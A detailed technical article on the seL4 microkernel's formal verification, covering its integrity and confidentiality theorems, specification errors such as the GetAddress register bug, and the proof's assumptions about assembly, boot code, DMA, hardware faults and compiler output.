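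### User programs as arbitrary changes

The integrity theorem covers what the kernel does when a program calls it. Most of the time, though, a program runs directly on the processor and changes memory without calling the kernel. A proof about whole systems must also model these changes.

In 2009 the team modelled all user-level software as one actor that could change any memory the kernel had assigned to user level. This model was enough to prove that no program can corrupt the kernel. The team could not use it to prove that programs are separated from each other, because it allowed a driver to overwrite the key store's memory no matter what the page tables contained.

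Daum, Billing and Klein, in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*, published a more precise model in 2014. In each step of the new model:

1. The current thread's page tables determine which physical memory it can reach, and with what permissions.
2. The program receives its registers and the contents of the memory it may read, and nothing else.
3. The program picks new contents for its registers and memory in any way at all.
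4. Of the changes to memory, only those at addresses the program may write take effect.

The theorem holds for every way of picking the new contents in the third step. Every real program, including a faulty or hostile one, picks them in one of these ways, so a program's bugs never contradict the specification. If the key store has a bug that makes it send a key to the logger in plain text, the kernel will still deliver the message correctly. A designer who needs to know more about one program can replace its arbitrary choice with an exact model of that program and leave the other programs' choices arbitrary.

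In the new model, a user program's writes go wherever its page tables point, so Daum and colleagues had to prove that the page tables never point at the kernel's own data. The old model had simply assumed this. To prove it, they had to strengthen the kernel's invariants, and they estimate that the work took about seven person-months.

### A driver with the wrong mapping

Suppose a product has three components on seL4: a network driver, a key store that holds secret keys, and a logger that records events from the other two. The designer trusts none of them to stay within bounds, and wants the kernel to protect the keys from the driver. The intended policy has these arrows:

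| From | Authority | To |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Send | Endpoint 1 |
| Logger | Receive | Endpoint 1 |
| Key store | Send | Endpoint 2 |
| Logger | Receive | Endpoint 2 |

Each component also has full authority over itself and Reset authority over the endpoints it uses. The policy is well formed for all three.

The program that sets up the system then mistakenly maps page K, where the key store keeps its keys, into the driver's address space with write permission. The kernel checks that the program holds suitable capabilities to the page and to the driver's address space. The program does, so the kernel adds the entry to the page table, as the specification requires. On the ARM processors that Daum and colleagues modelled, a program that can write to a page can also read it, so the driver can now both read and overwrite the keys.

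Later the driver overwrites a key with an ordinary store instruction. The kernel isn't running, so it can't block the write, and the model of user programs permits the write because the page table does. None of this violates the specification, so functional correctness still holds.

The conformity premise fails because the state contains the arrows (driver, Read, key store) and (driver, Write, key store), and the policy contains neither. Conformity concerns all authority in the system, not only that of the running component. Under the intended policy, the theorem therefore no longer applies to any component's kernel calls, including those of the logger, which has no improper access.

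The designer could respond by adding the two arrows to the policy. The policy would remain well formed, because the conditions do not forbid Read or Write between labels. The theorem would apply again, and it would still show that the logger cannot alter the keys. But the policy would now allow the driver to do the damage that the designer wanted to prevent.

A setup mistake can also break the premise that the policy is well formed. If the setup program gave the driver a capability to the key store's thread, the driver would have Control over another label. No policy that allowed this would be well formed for the driver, so the theorem would not limit what the driver could do.

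| Situation | Premise that fails | What integrity gives |
|---|---|---|
| Writable mapping, intended policy | State does not conform | Nothing, for any component |
| Writable mapping, arrows added to policy | None | Limits on the logger and the key store; the driver may change keys |
| Driver controls the key store's thread, arrow added to policy | Policy not well formed for the driver | Limits on the logger and the key store; none on the driver |

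In all three situations the kernel's code does what its specification describes. Page tables also do not stop a device from writing to memory directly (DMA), so a driver that controls such a device may not need the faulty mapping.

### Confidentiality compares two runs

Comparing memory before and after a single run of the system is enough to check integrity in that run, but defining a leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. If the driver receives the number 7, for example, the number reveals something about a key only if the driver would have received a different number with a different key.

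Noninterference, the form of confidentiality that the team proved for seL4, makes this comparison precise. For an observer d, write s ~d t if the states s and t agree on everything that d may read. They may differ in any other way, for instance in the keys. Now let a component that may not send information to d take the same step from both states, leading to s′ and t′. Noninterference requires that

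s ~d t ⟹ s′ ~d t′

If, before the step, the two states agree on everything d can read, they still agree on it afterwards. When the running component may send information to d, this is guaranteed only if the states also agree beforehand on everything that component can read, since it may pass any of it on.

The team proved a variant called intransitive noninterference, which suits systems where a secret may leave only through a particular component. For example, a policy may let information flow from the key store to an encryption program and from there to the network, but not directly from the key store to the network. The theorem guarantees that the keys can reach the network only through the encryption program. Whether that program encrypts them properly depends on its own code.

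### Why refinement does not preserve confidentiality

Integrity is easy to carry over from the specification to the code, because the code can produce only some of the outcomes that the specification allows. If no allowed outcome changes the key store's memory, then no outcome of the code does either.

Confidentiality can get lost on the way down. Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, use the scheduler to explain why. The original specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread. Suppose threads A and B are both runnable, and the kernel's code picks between them by looking at one secret bit:

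| Secret bit | Specification allows | Code picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A or B | A |
| 1 | A or B | B |

The specification allows the same outcomes in both rows, so it seems to reveal nothing about the secret bit. The code always picks one of the allowed outcomes, so it is a correct refinement. But anyone who can see which thread runs learns the bit.

A stronger property would require every outcome the specification allows from one state to look the same to the observer as every outcome it allows from the other. Refinement preserves this property, because the code's smaller sets of outcomes leave fewer pairs to compare. But the original specification lacks it. Even if the secret is the same in both runs, the specification allows A in one and B in the other, and an observer can tell these apart. The team therefore needed a specification without choices that an observer could notice.

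### Making the specification deterministic

Matichuk and Murray found that the specification, at about 5,500 lines, used nondeterministic choice to hide implementation details in only three main places: the scheduler, the order in which the kernel assigns the numbers that the hardware uses to tell address spaces apart, and the order in which it deletes capabilities when a program revokes them.

The obvious repair was to write a second specification with these choices fixed. About 98% of it would have been a copy of the first, and the team would have had to prove refinement between the two and maintain both. The team instead made the existing specification adjustable. They illustrate the method with a program that hands out numbers from a set of free ones:

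- In the original version, the program may pick any free number.
- In the adjustable version, a placeholder function first proposes some candidates, and it may use extra data to do so.
- If the candidates are all free and there is at least one, the program picks from them. Otherwise it ignores the proposal and picks from all the free numbers.

If the placeholder returns every free number, the result is the original specification. If it returns only the first number on an ordered list, no choice remains. Whatever function fills the placeholder, the program picks a number that the original specification allowed, so any property proved for the adjustable version holds for all versions.

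To apply the method, the team changed about 2% of the specification and 1,000 of some 65,000 lines of existing proofs. Integrity and authority confinement then held for both the original and the deterministic versions without further work. The team deliberately kept the original, looser version because integrity proved there holds for every sensible scheduler, so a developer can later change the scheduler without losing integrity.

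A second obstacle was that the refinement theorem compared little besides registers and user-level memory. Refinement can transfer only properties of the state that the theorem compares. Daum and colleagues extended the comparison to the entire state of the abstract specification, which took another seven to eight person-months.

### Scheduling domains

The scheduler's actual behaviour leaked information, so fixing the choices in the specification was not enough. If the highest-priority ready thread always runs, a thread can signal to others by switching between ready and waiting. By September 2012 the team had proved confidentiality for about 98% of the kernel. Andronick and colleagues concluded that confidentiality could not be proved for the rest, which handled scheduling and interrupts, unless those parts behaved more like a separation kernel, which divides a machine into isolated partitions.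 Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the proof was complete and that it shows how to configure seL4 as a separation kernel.

In that configuration, seL4 uses a domain scheduler. The designer assigns each thread to a domain, and the kernel gives the domains turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. Threads in one domain cannot affect when another domain's turn comes. The ordinary priority rule applies only among the threads of the current domain. If none of them has any work, the processor stays idle until the turn is over, so this protection reduces performance.

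Confidentiality therefore depends on more assumptions than integrity. According to the seL4 Foundation, it holds between scheduling domains, not between arbitrary threads. If the driver, the key store and the logger from the example share a domain, the integrity theorem can still rule out the driver changing the keys, but no theorem rules out every way the driver could learn something about them. To get both guarantees, the designer has to put the driver and the key store in separate domains.

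The policy must also account for information that flows against the direction of a message. A sender at an ordinary endpoint waits until a receiver is ready, and this wait reveals information about the receiver. The confidentiality policy distinguishes these synchronous messages from asynchronous notifications, for which the sender does not wait. The theorem depends on hardware assumptions beyond those for functional correctness. It covers only stored values, not what can be inferred from how long operations take.

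The security proofs do not cover every verified configuration. The seL4 Foundation lists which properties hold for which processor and options. A build may have a complete proof of functional correctness but no proof of confidentiality.

### capDL and the system initialiser

The security theorems assume that the system starts in a state that conforms to the policy. In 2011, Sewell and colleagues left the problem of producing that state to future work. Klein and colleagues date the proof that filled this gap to 2013.

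It relies on capDL (capability distribution language), in which developers describe the complete set of objects and capabilities that a system should have after start-up. A program called the system initialiser reads the description when the machine starts, creates the objects and distributes the capabilities. According to the seL4 Foundation, the resulting system provably conforms to the description, in configurations that support this proof. In the key store example, a correct description would contain entries like these (in simplified notation):

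```
key store's page table:  entry 16 → page K (read, write)
driver's page table:     entry 16 → page D (read, write)
```

With a verified initialiser, a bug in the setup program can no longer accidentally map page K into the driver's address space, but an error in the description still can. If the description's second line contained K instead of D, the initialiser would create that mapping, and its proof would still hold.

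Such an error is easier to find than a bug in the setup program because the description is a static list. A tool could compute its arrows and report any that the policy lacks, which in this example would be (driver, Read, key store) and (driver, Write, key store). The designer still has to write the right policy, choose the labels and domains, and decide which components to trust. The initialiser fixes only the starting state, and a router manager can still change the system after that.

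To verify trusted components, developers need to know what seL4's system calls do from the caller's point of view. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) calls the difference between this view and what the existing proofs cover the "kernel–userland gap". The reference manual describes each call in English, but nobody has yet finished a formal proof that the abstract specification matches these descriptions.

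The gap affects an existing proof about Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4. Researchers have verified Microkit's main message-handling loop, but they assumed that each call has certain effects if certain conditions hold beforehand. The missing proofs would justify that assumption. Calls that wait are particularly hard to verify. A program that calls `seL4_Recv` when no message is ready stops until another program sends one, and in the meantime the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts. A proof has to show that none of these disturbs what the waiting program relies on. Sison reports that such proofs are almost complete for some important cases, and that his group will begin with the calls that Microkit uses.

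## Errors in the specification

People wrote the roughly 5,500 lines of seL4's abstract specification, and any line may contain an error. A specification error is behaviour that the specification allows or requires but that its authors or users did not intend. If the C code behaves in the same unintended way, the correctness proof still succeeds.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to verify a program that sorts a list of integers. The specification they write lets the program, given a list xs, return any list ys that satisfies

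ys[i] ≤ ys[j] whenever i < j

The program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The empty list counts as ordered because it has no two elements to compare. In the notation of the seL4 theorem, C(xs) contains only the empty list and A(xs) contains every ordered list, so C(xs) ⊆ A(xs) for every xs. The program also terminates and has no undefined behavior. A proof assistant would correctly accept this proof.

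The specification lacks any condition that links the output to the input. Some of the obvious repairs still let a useless program through:

| Condition added to "ys is ordered" | Program that passes | Output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return the empty list | (empty) |
| ys is as long as xs | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| ys is as long as xs and contains only values from xs | Repeat the smallest value | 1, 1, 1 |
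| Each value occurs in ys exactly as often as in xs | Any program that really sorts | 1, 2, 3 |

The last condition is enough for integers but may not be for records. If a shop sorts its orders by customer name, the condition lets two orders from the same customer swap places, even if a clerk expects them to stay in order of arrival. Whether the task included keeping that order cannot be determined mathematically.

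A specification can also require the wrong thing. If the programmer types ≥ instead of ≤ in the specification of an ascending sort, the proof will fail for a correct program and succeed for one that sorts in descending order.

### What the theorem compares

The proof compares the code only with the specification, so it can succeed even if the specification leaves out something the programmer wanted. For example, if a specification allows every outcome in every state, any program that terminates without failing refines it. The theorem also holds, whatever the code does, if the specification copies the code's behaviour exactly.

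Work on the proof exposes some specification errors, because the proof cannot proceed where code and specification disagree. The team then has to decide which to correct. The seL4 team corrected specification errors in this way before 2009. Once the proof is complete, the errors that remain are those on which code and specification agree. To find them, developers have to compare the specification with something outside the refinement proof.

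### Proving properties of the specification

The seL4 team proves its main invariants about the abstract specification itself. The proof that the detailed design refines the specification uses these invariants, according to *Design Spec Refinement Proof*, the developers' notes on that step. If the specification had included a delete operation that freed an object but left a reference the kernel might follow, the proof of the invariants would have failed.

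Invariants rule out specifications that would make the kernel's own records inconsistent, but they do not rule out unwanted behaviour that keeps those records consistent. Similarly, a sorting program might be required to give the same result when a list is sorted twice as when it is sorted once, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement.

The security theorems catch a different kind of error, in which an operation lets one component change or learn another's data without authority. The work on confidentiality exposed such a leak in the ordinary scheduler, so the team adopted the domain scheduler. But a useless kernel that rejected every system call would still satisfy integrity and confidentiality, because no component could use it to affect or observe another.

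The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

### Running, testing and reading

Klein and colleagues describe a design cycle in which developers ran user programs on the Haskell prototype, connected to a hardware simulator, before the C code existed. People who run software on a prototype soon notice a missing function or an awkward argument that a reader of several thousand lines of logic might miss. Because the detailed design refines the specification, unwanted behaviour in the prototype usually means the specification has an error too. The trials reveal only the behaviour that the chosen programs trigger.

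The finished kernel also has a suite of functional tests, and the Foundation runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some of them run code already proven to match its specification, and the Foundation describes their purpose as "testing the specification". These tests are meant less to achieve coverage than to check that the interface does what the developers intended. Other tests check that libraries and frameworks still work after the kernel's interface changes.

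Running the faulty sorting program on 3, 1, 2 in one such test and comparing the result with 1, 2, 3 would expose the error, although a correct proof about every possible input had not. The test catches the error because its author worked out the expected answer without using the specification. If the author had copied the answer from the specification, the test would have repeated the error. A mistake in a rarely used combination of arguments can still survive hundreds of such tests.

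Most users judge the kernel by the *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026), which describes the system calls in English. Careful readers sometimes find that the kernel doesn't behave as the manual describes. In September 2016 a user on the project's mailing list quoted a sentence from the manual saying that seL4 offers no way to obtain the physical address of a page from its capability. The same manual documented a call, GetAddress, that does this. Klein (2016) replied that the sentence had once been true, called it a "classic documentation problem" and promised to remove it.

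In that case the kernel was right and the manual was wrong. Comparing the two shows only that they disagree, so somebody still has to decide which one to change. The developers also publish a list of behaviour that users might not expect. For example, *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* warns that the default version of the kernel needs careful configuration for real-time use.

### The overwritten message-info register

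The specification of GetAddress later turned out to have an error. Device drivers use this call because they usually have to give a device a physical address when setting up a DMA transfer. On 32-bit ARM processors, the kernel returns the result in the caller's registers. R2 holds the first word of data, here the address, and R1 holds the message info, a packed value that includes the length of the reply. After a successful GetAddress, R1 should give a length of one.

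The old specification described the call in three steps:

1. Write the address to the caller's first message register.
2. Write a message info with length one.
3. Return an empty list as the result of the operation.

The kernel then ran its general reply step, which builds a reply from the list the operation returned. That list was empty, so the kernel replaced the length from the second step with zero. The caller received the right address in R2, but the message info indicated that the reply contained no data.

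Under the old description, the kernel also changed the registers of callers that had not asked for a reply. The kernel skips the general reply step when a caller requests no reply, but the first two steps, which changed the registers, had no such condition.

In August 2021, Klein removed the two manual writes from the specification and put the address into the returned list (Klein, *aspec*, 2021). The general step now builds one reply of the right length, and only if the caller wants it. Klein explained that the old text had "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C", and named seL4 pull request 243 as the fix for the C code. His change covers the specifications for two variants of 32-bit ARM, for RISC-V and for 64-bit Intel-compatible processors.

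The proof also had to change, because the old specification required a length of zero whenever the caller asked for a reply, and a corrected C function would have failed its proof. In *refine+crefine*, Barry and Klein (2022) deleted the lemma that matched the old C function to the old specification and proved a new one. Their update added 234 lines and removed 131. Refinement held both before and after the fix, but for different specifications.

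The fix appeared in a July 2024 release. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists nine operations that no longer overwrite the register. It puts them under "Other Changes", not among the security-relevant changes. Klein's note confirms a specification error only for GetAddress. Two of the other operations, ReadVMCS and WriteVMCS, belong to Intel's virtualisation extensions, which the Foundation counts among the unverified configurations, so their error was an ordinary bug in code without a proof.

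Most of the checks could not have found the GetAddress error. The invariants held because the consistency of the kernel's records doesn't depend on the length of a reply. The register belongs to the calling thread, and the integrity theorem allows the kernel to make any change to the caller's own data. A reviewer who read only the description of GetAddress would have seen it correctly set the length to one. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have had to remember that a later step writes to the same register. A test that made the call and checked the length of the reply would have failed on its first run.

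### Whether this was a bug

In 2025, commenters on the forum Hacker News argued about this case while discussing Heiser's introduction to seL4. One called it a memory corruption flaw and wrote that the proof was less comprehensive than people had been led to believe. Another answered that the kernel had overwritten a user program's register, which made the interface harder to use but did not threaten the kernel's safety. A third objected that a kernel that writes into other programs' memory is unfit for safety-critical work.

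The second commenter is closest to the facts. The kernel wrote to the registers where the calling program receives replies, and the specification determined what it wrote. The error did not let any program change another program's data, so it was less serious than "memory corruption" normally suggests.

Even so, the commenters disagreed about what to call the error. One said the kernel's code had no bug, because it matched the specification and the mistake was in the specification. Two good arguments support this reading. It gives "bug" a definite meaning that a proof can address, the same meaning the Foundation uses when it states that verified code has had no functional correctness defects since 2009. It also fits the situation of anyone who proves a user program correct against the abstract specification. Such a proof would have had to handle a reply of length zero, because the specification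 described one, and the program would have worked.

The opposing commenter compared the kernel to a bridge that collapses even though its builders followed the specification. The builders' compliance does not help the people on the bridge. Most software on seL4 has no proof, and its developers rely on the manual and on what they reasonably expect a reply to contain. If their code checks the length before it reads the address, it treats the address as missing. No commenter named a program that had failed in this way, so the harm to users is possible but undocumented.

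Klein called the behaviour of the C code wrong, and the team corrected both the code and the specification. The narrower claim that the code met its specification still holds, but the case shows that "bug free" does not mean the kernel will always behave as a programmer expects. GetAddress existed by September 2016, so its faulty reply may have stood for about five years before the specification changed.

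### Whether more theorems only move the problem

If the specification may be wrong, the team can prove a property of it. A sceptic can reply that this only moves the doubt to another statement, because the property is also a formal statement that somebody wrote and may be wrong too. A further theorem about the property would raise the same doubt.

Nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties expected of it. Heiser conceded this in March 2026, writing that the expectation is "inherently informal and thus not formally verifiable". He added that proving specific properties brings one closer to that goal.

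seL4's own history contains an example of the problem moving. The 2009 theorem had a sound proof, but its model of user programs was too coarse to show that the kernel separates them, so Daum and colleagues replaced that model.

Some statements are much easier to check than others, so the sceptic's conclusion still does not follow. The integrity theorem has a short formula with three alternatives. To judge it, a reader also needs the kinds of authority, the conditions on policies and the rules for which changes each authority permits. These definitions deserve the same care as the theorem. Together with the formula, they are still far shorter than 5,500 lines, and a reader can ask whether each part describes the protection they want.

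The integrity theorem also helps expose errors in the specification because it describes what no sequence of operations may do, while the specification describes what each operation does. A mistake can escape notice only if it is compatible with both statements. This helps less when the same people write both with the same misunderstanding.

Shorter statements are easier to check, but they also require less. In the sorting example, the shortest specification, "The output is ordered", is also the worst. Two short conditions fully determine the result of sorting integers, but nobody has found a comparable pair for an operating-system kernel. Integrity and confidentiality leave much undetermined, since a kernel that refuses every call satisfies both. The long specification is therefore still necessary, and each short theorem tests one aspect of it.

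Short statements about single system calls could test other aspects of the specification. Sison's group has begun to prove such statements from the caller's point of view. For GetAddress, one such statement could be that after the call, the reply has length one and contains the physical address of the page. Anyone who tried to prove this from the old specification would have got stuck on the length and found the error without running the kernel. They would have had to take the expected length from the manual or from their own idea of what a reply should contain.

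## What the proof assumes about compilers, hardware and unverified code

Even an error-free specification helps only if the real machine behaves like the proof's model of it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists six assumptions behind functional correctness. They concern assembly code, boot code, the management of caches and address translation, the kernel's own use of virtual memory, devices that write to memory directly, and the hardware in general. A seventh, about leaks that the hardware model does not represent, applies only to confidentiality.

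The Foundation argues that these assumptions are not a weakness, because anyone who wants to trust the kernel now has to examine only a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. This argument is fair about the work saved but barely addresses the damage a false assumption can do. One wrong instruction in the assembly code can put the kernel into a state about which the theorem guarantees nothing.

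According to the seL4 Foundation, the team lists the kernel's entry points once by hand, and Isabelle then requires either a proof or a stated assumption for every C function that those entry points call. The functions with assumptions are those that run only at boot and those of the machine interface, which mostly wrap a few assembly instructions. Developers can check whether a source file is part of the proof's input by changing it and rebuilding the kernel. The build merges all the C code for the chosen options into one file, `kernel_all_pp.c`, and if the change doesn't affect this file, the source file is not part of the input.

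### Assembly code

The Arm kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly, and the other versions contain a similar amount. Some of this code accesses hardware directly. The rest runs when the processor enters or leaves the kernel, saving the registers of the interrupted program and loading those of the next one. Klein and colleagues state that they do not prove that registers are saved and restored correctly, or that the kernel switches threads correctly as it exits.

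If the kernel's exit code missed one register, the next thread would start with a value left over from the previous one, and information would pass between two components that the policy keeps apart. This would happen even if the C code were correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a mistake of this kind affected one register on some verified Arm builds until July 2026.

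Other research groups have verified thread switching and assembly code in other systems. The seL4 Foundation considers the remaining difficulty to be combining these methods with the seL4 proof in one framework. For now, people review seL4's assembly code by hand.

The proofs now have to deal with some of this problem. On 64-bit Arm, virtual-processor and floating-point registers can still hold one thread's values after the kernel switches to another. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the security proofs needed new techniques to handle this.

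### Boot code

The 1,200 lines of boot code must put the kernel in an initial state that satisfies the invariants. If the code created two kernel objects that overlapped in memory, Inv(s) would be false from the start, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything about the kernel's behavior. The security theorems depend on the same invariants, so they would fail too.

The figure of 1,200 lines comes from the original Arm kernel. In January 2020, the 64-bit RISC-V kernel had about 9,400 lines of source code and the 64-bit Intel kernel had 16,000 to 18,000. The seL4 Foundation attributes most of the difference to initialisation, so on Intel-compatible machines this assumption covers several thousand lines of initialisation code.

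Boot code is easier to test than the rest of the kernel. It runs once per boot, before any untrusted program exists, and does much the same thing each time on the same board. Surprises come mainly from the firmware, which describes the machine's memory and devices to the boot code. The July 2026 release added checks on the memory regions that the kernel receives at boot and on a table that the firmware supplies on Intel-compatible machines.

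The team once proved the boot code of an earlier version correct down to the detailed design, but not to C. In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported new progress on including it in the proof, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still lists kernel start-up as a feature that no verified configuration covers. More recently, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, which builds a cloud platform on seL4, has proposed running a separate program before the kernel to decide which memory and devices the kernel gets and hand it a list. He expects this to make the required starting state easier to specify. Someone would still have to trust or verify that program.

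### Caches and address translation

A processor's cache holds copies of recently used memory, and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent results of looking up addresses in page tables. When the memory or page tables change, the kernel may have to discard these entries, which it does through functions in the machine interface. The proof assumes that these functions work and that they have no effect on the memory the C code accesses.

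In the key store example, suppose the setup program takes a page away from the network driver and gives it to the key store. The kernel deletes the entry in the driver's page table and issues an instruction to remove it from the TLB. If that instruction is wrong, the processor continues to use the old entry, and the driver can read and overwrite the keys. The formal model has no TLB and looks up addresses directly in the page tables, so in the model the driver loses access as soon as the page table changes. The integrity theorem would therefore not hold on the real machine, even though it is true of the model.

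The Foundation writes these assumptions in formal logic, so readers can see exactly which functions they concern. It also directs many of its tests at them. An assumption that a function has no side effects can still be wrong in unexpected ways. The crash in a verified configuration mentioned earlier came from a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped.

### The kernel's own view of memory

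Virtual memory uses page tables to give each program its own addresses. The proof fully covers how the kernel uses virtual memory to separate programs. The proof's assumption about virtual memory concerns the kernel's own reads and writes, which on Arm processors also go through address translation.

The C model omits the translation from virtual to physical addresses and treats memory as one flat array of bytes. The team justifies this with its proof that every address space contains a fixed region of kernel memory, where each kernel address always maps to the same physical address. It also proved other conditions that it considered necessary for the flat model to be accurate.

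This argument is weaker than the rest of the proof because Isabelle does not check that the list of conditions is complete. The C parser adds guards against errors such as null pointer accesses, and the proof cannot be finished until each guard is shown to hold. Address translation creates no such obligations because the model does not include it.

If the team had not noticed that a newly created address space also needs the kernel window, Isabelle would still have accepted the proof, but the real kernel would have crashed after switching to that address space. The team did think of this condition, but the proof would not reveal any that the team missed, so, as the Foundation puts it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

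The assembly code is easier to check than the flat model of memory. A reader can compare its 340 lines with a stated premise, but checking the memory model requires knowing how the processor translates addresses and asking whether anything is missing. Rafal Kolanski and Gerwin Klein showed in 2009 that a model can include the kernel's own address translation, so that the proof would have to deal with every case. Klein and colleagues present their reliance on an informal argument as a decision about where to put limited effort.

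### Devices that write to memory directly

Page tables do not restrict a device with direct memory access (DMA), such as a network card that copies incoming packets into memory by itself. The driver writes a physical address into one of the card's registers, and the card puts the next packet there. If that address is in kernel memory, the packet overwrites what the kernel stored there. The driver has made no forbidden system call, and the kernel may not be running when this happens.

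The proof therefore assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved. The Foundation explains that the driver of a DMA device "can and must be formally verified for the proof to carry over". This requirement takes away much of the benefit of running drivers at user level, since a faulty DMA driver can do as much damage as a faulty kernel. Fast network cards, disks and graphics processors nearly all use DMA, so few products can leave these devices out.

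Drivers without DMA can also violate an assumption of the proof. On some processors, writing to a read-only device register can cause a failure that halts the whole system. The Foundation asks developers either to verify such a driver or to place a small verified component between it and the device.

Many processors have a unit that restricts devices' access to memory, much as page tables restrict programs. Intel-compatible machines call it an IOMMU and Arm machines a System MMU. seL4 can use both kinds, but no verified configuration takes them into account. In a 2026 article, Heiser describes running an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, with an IOMMU limiting its device, and concludes that the driver cannot compromise the rest of the system. The design is sound and far safer than unrestricted DMA, but it relies on unverified kernel code for the IOMMU, so the theorem does not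 support his conclusion. Heiser's group is now working on what he calls "a clean model for IOMMU support".

The other approach is to verify the drivers, which becomes more realistic as they get smaller. For one Ethernet controller, Heiser's group has a 569-line driver, while the Linux driver has 4,775 lines. At the 2026 summit, Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois presented a proof about an Ethernet driver written in C for an existing product. His team had to derive a model of the device from Intel's datasheet and replaced the seL4 system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. The proof therefore depends on the accuracy of the datasheet and the stand-ins.

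Liam Murphy of UNSW warns in the same seL4 Foundation collection that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group instead derives device specifications from the hardware's source code and proves that the hardware meets them. It can do this because it uses an open chip design, but most manufacturers do not publish their designs.

### Faulty and overstressed hardware

The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. Programmers who test their software make the same assumptions, but Klein and colleagues do not consider them trivial. They observe that the lists of known faults (errata) are often the longer sections of a processor manual.

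Verifiers can sometimes add a known hardware fault to the formal model. One development board the team used often signalled interrupts that the kernel had switched off. The model doesn't allow this, so according to the model the code that handles such interrupts can never run and ought to be removed. Klein and colleagues suggest changing the model to allow the faulty signal and mark it as a fault. The team could then prove that the kernel raises an alarm when it occurs.

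Physical faults are harder to model. Heat, radiation and overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed) can change stored values or computed results. Heiser adds Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip.

Rowhammer contradicts the proof's model of user programs, in which a program can change only memory it has permission to write. With Rowhammer, a program reads its own memory, which it is allowed to do, and this flips bits in memory that doesn't belong to it. If a flipped bit is in a page table, the program may gain access to another component's page without making a system call. When hardware misbehaves like this, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". Any defence has to come from the memory chips or from the way the system arranges its data in memory.

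Formal specifications of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, and translation validation uses them. They describe what each instruction should do, but as Heiser notes, nobody guarantees that a given processor follows them.

### From machine code back to C

The proof of the C code originally assumed that the compiler and the linker (the program that joins compiled pieces into one file) made no mistakes and gave C the same meaning as Isabelle's C parser. GCC, the compiler the team uses, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far more than the kernel.

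The team first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. This required only minor changes to the kernel's code, but the first kernel built this way crashed because the team's instructions to the linker relied on GCC behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee. Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's theorem to apply only to programs that follow the C standard, which the kernel violates when it converts integers into pointers. CompCert therefore made errors less likely, but it did not provide a theorem that could be combined with the existing ones about seL4.

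In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein took a different approach, translation validation, which leaves GCC unverified and checks only its output. Klein and colleagues describe how the check proceeds:

1. The proof assistant HOL4 reads the finished kernel file as a sequence of numbers. A formal model of the Arm instruction set, developed in Cambridge and tested extensively against real processors, gives each instruction a meaning.
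2. A tool written by Myreen decompiles the code. For each function in the machine code, it produces a mathematical function that describes the effect on registers and memory, and HOL4 proves that the instructions have this effect.
3. On the other side, Isabelle adjusts the formal meaning of the C code. The C model keeps global variables apart from the rest of memory, while machine code has them in memory, so the team proves that moving them changes nothing. This step uses the kernel's invariants.
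4. Software translates both descriptions into a simple common language in which each function is a graph of operations and jumps.
5. Automatic solvers compare the two graphs of each function.

For a function without loops, the last step is to have a solver search for starting values on which the C version runs without a fault but the machine version gives a different result. If the solver shows that there are none, the two versions agree wherever the C version runs without a fault. The team tries Z3 first, with a short time limit, because it is fast. It passes any questions that Z3 leaves open to SONOLAR, which is slower but better at reasoning about memory and machine words.

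Loops need more work because a solver cannot handle an unknown number of passes. Suppose a C loop clears 16 words of memory, one word per pass, and the compiler turns it into a loop that clears two words per pass. Then k passes of the machine loop correspond to 2k passes of the C loop. The tool looks for a correspondence like this, then has to show that the memories agree before the first pass, and that if they agree after k machine passes they also agree after k + 1. The second part compares one machine pass with two C passes, and neither side contains a loop, so the solvers can check it. By induction, the memories agree at the end.

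Other translation validation tools usually fail on kernels because they have to assume the rules of the C standard. The tool used for seL4 can rely on facts the correctness proof has already established, such as that a pointer is valid at a particular point in the code, so it can check code that doesn't follow the standard.

### Coverage of the check

With GCC 4.5.1 at the moderate optimisation level, `-O1`, the check succeeded for every function in the original correctness proof. It failed for the machine interface, which uses special instructions missing from the Arm model, and for the fastpath, a hand-tuned shortcut for common messages that contains some of the same instructions. The team could still combine the results into one theorem about the whole kernel by stating an assumption about each function that failed.

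At the higher level, `-O2`, which developers normally use for seL4, Klein and colleagues reported these results in 2014:

| Outcome | Functions |
|---|---|
| Machine code matches C | 214 |
| Part of the machine interface, no C meaning to compare | 23 |
| Contains copied code from the machine interface | 15 |
| Contains a nested loop the tool could not handle | 1 |
| Other failures | 13 |
| Total | 266 |

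The third row arises because GCC at this level often copies a short function into the functions that call it. Klein and colleagues blamed the 13 other failures on shortcomings of the tool and expected to fix them.

Messages were slower at the moderate level. One sent through the fastpath took 304 processor cycles rather than 220, and one sent the ordinary way took 1,782 rather than 1,522. An older description from Trustworthy Systems limited the claim to "moderate optimisation levels". The Foundation now asks only for the correct compiler settings, which its build system can supply, and lists the check as covering all verified C code on 32-bit Arm.

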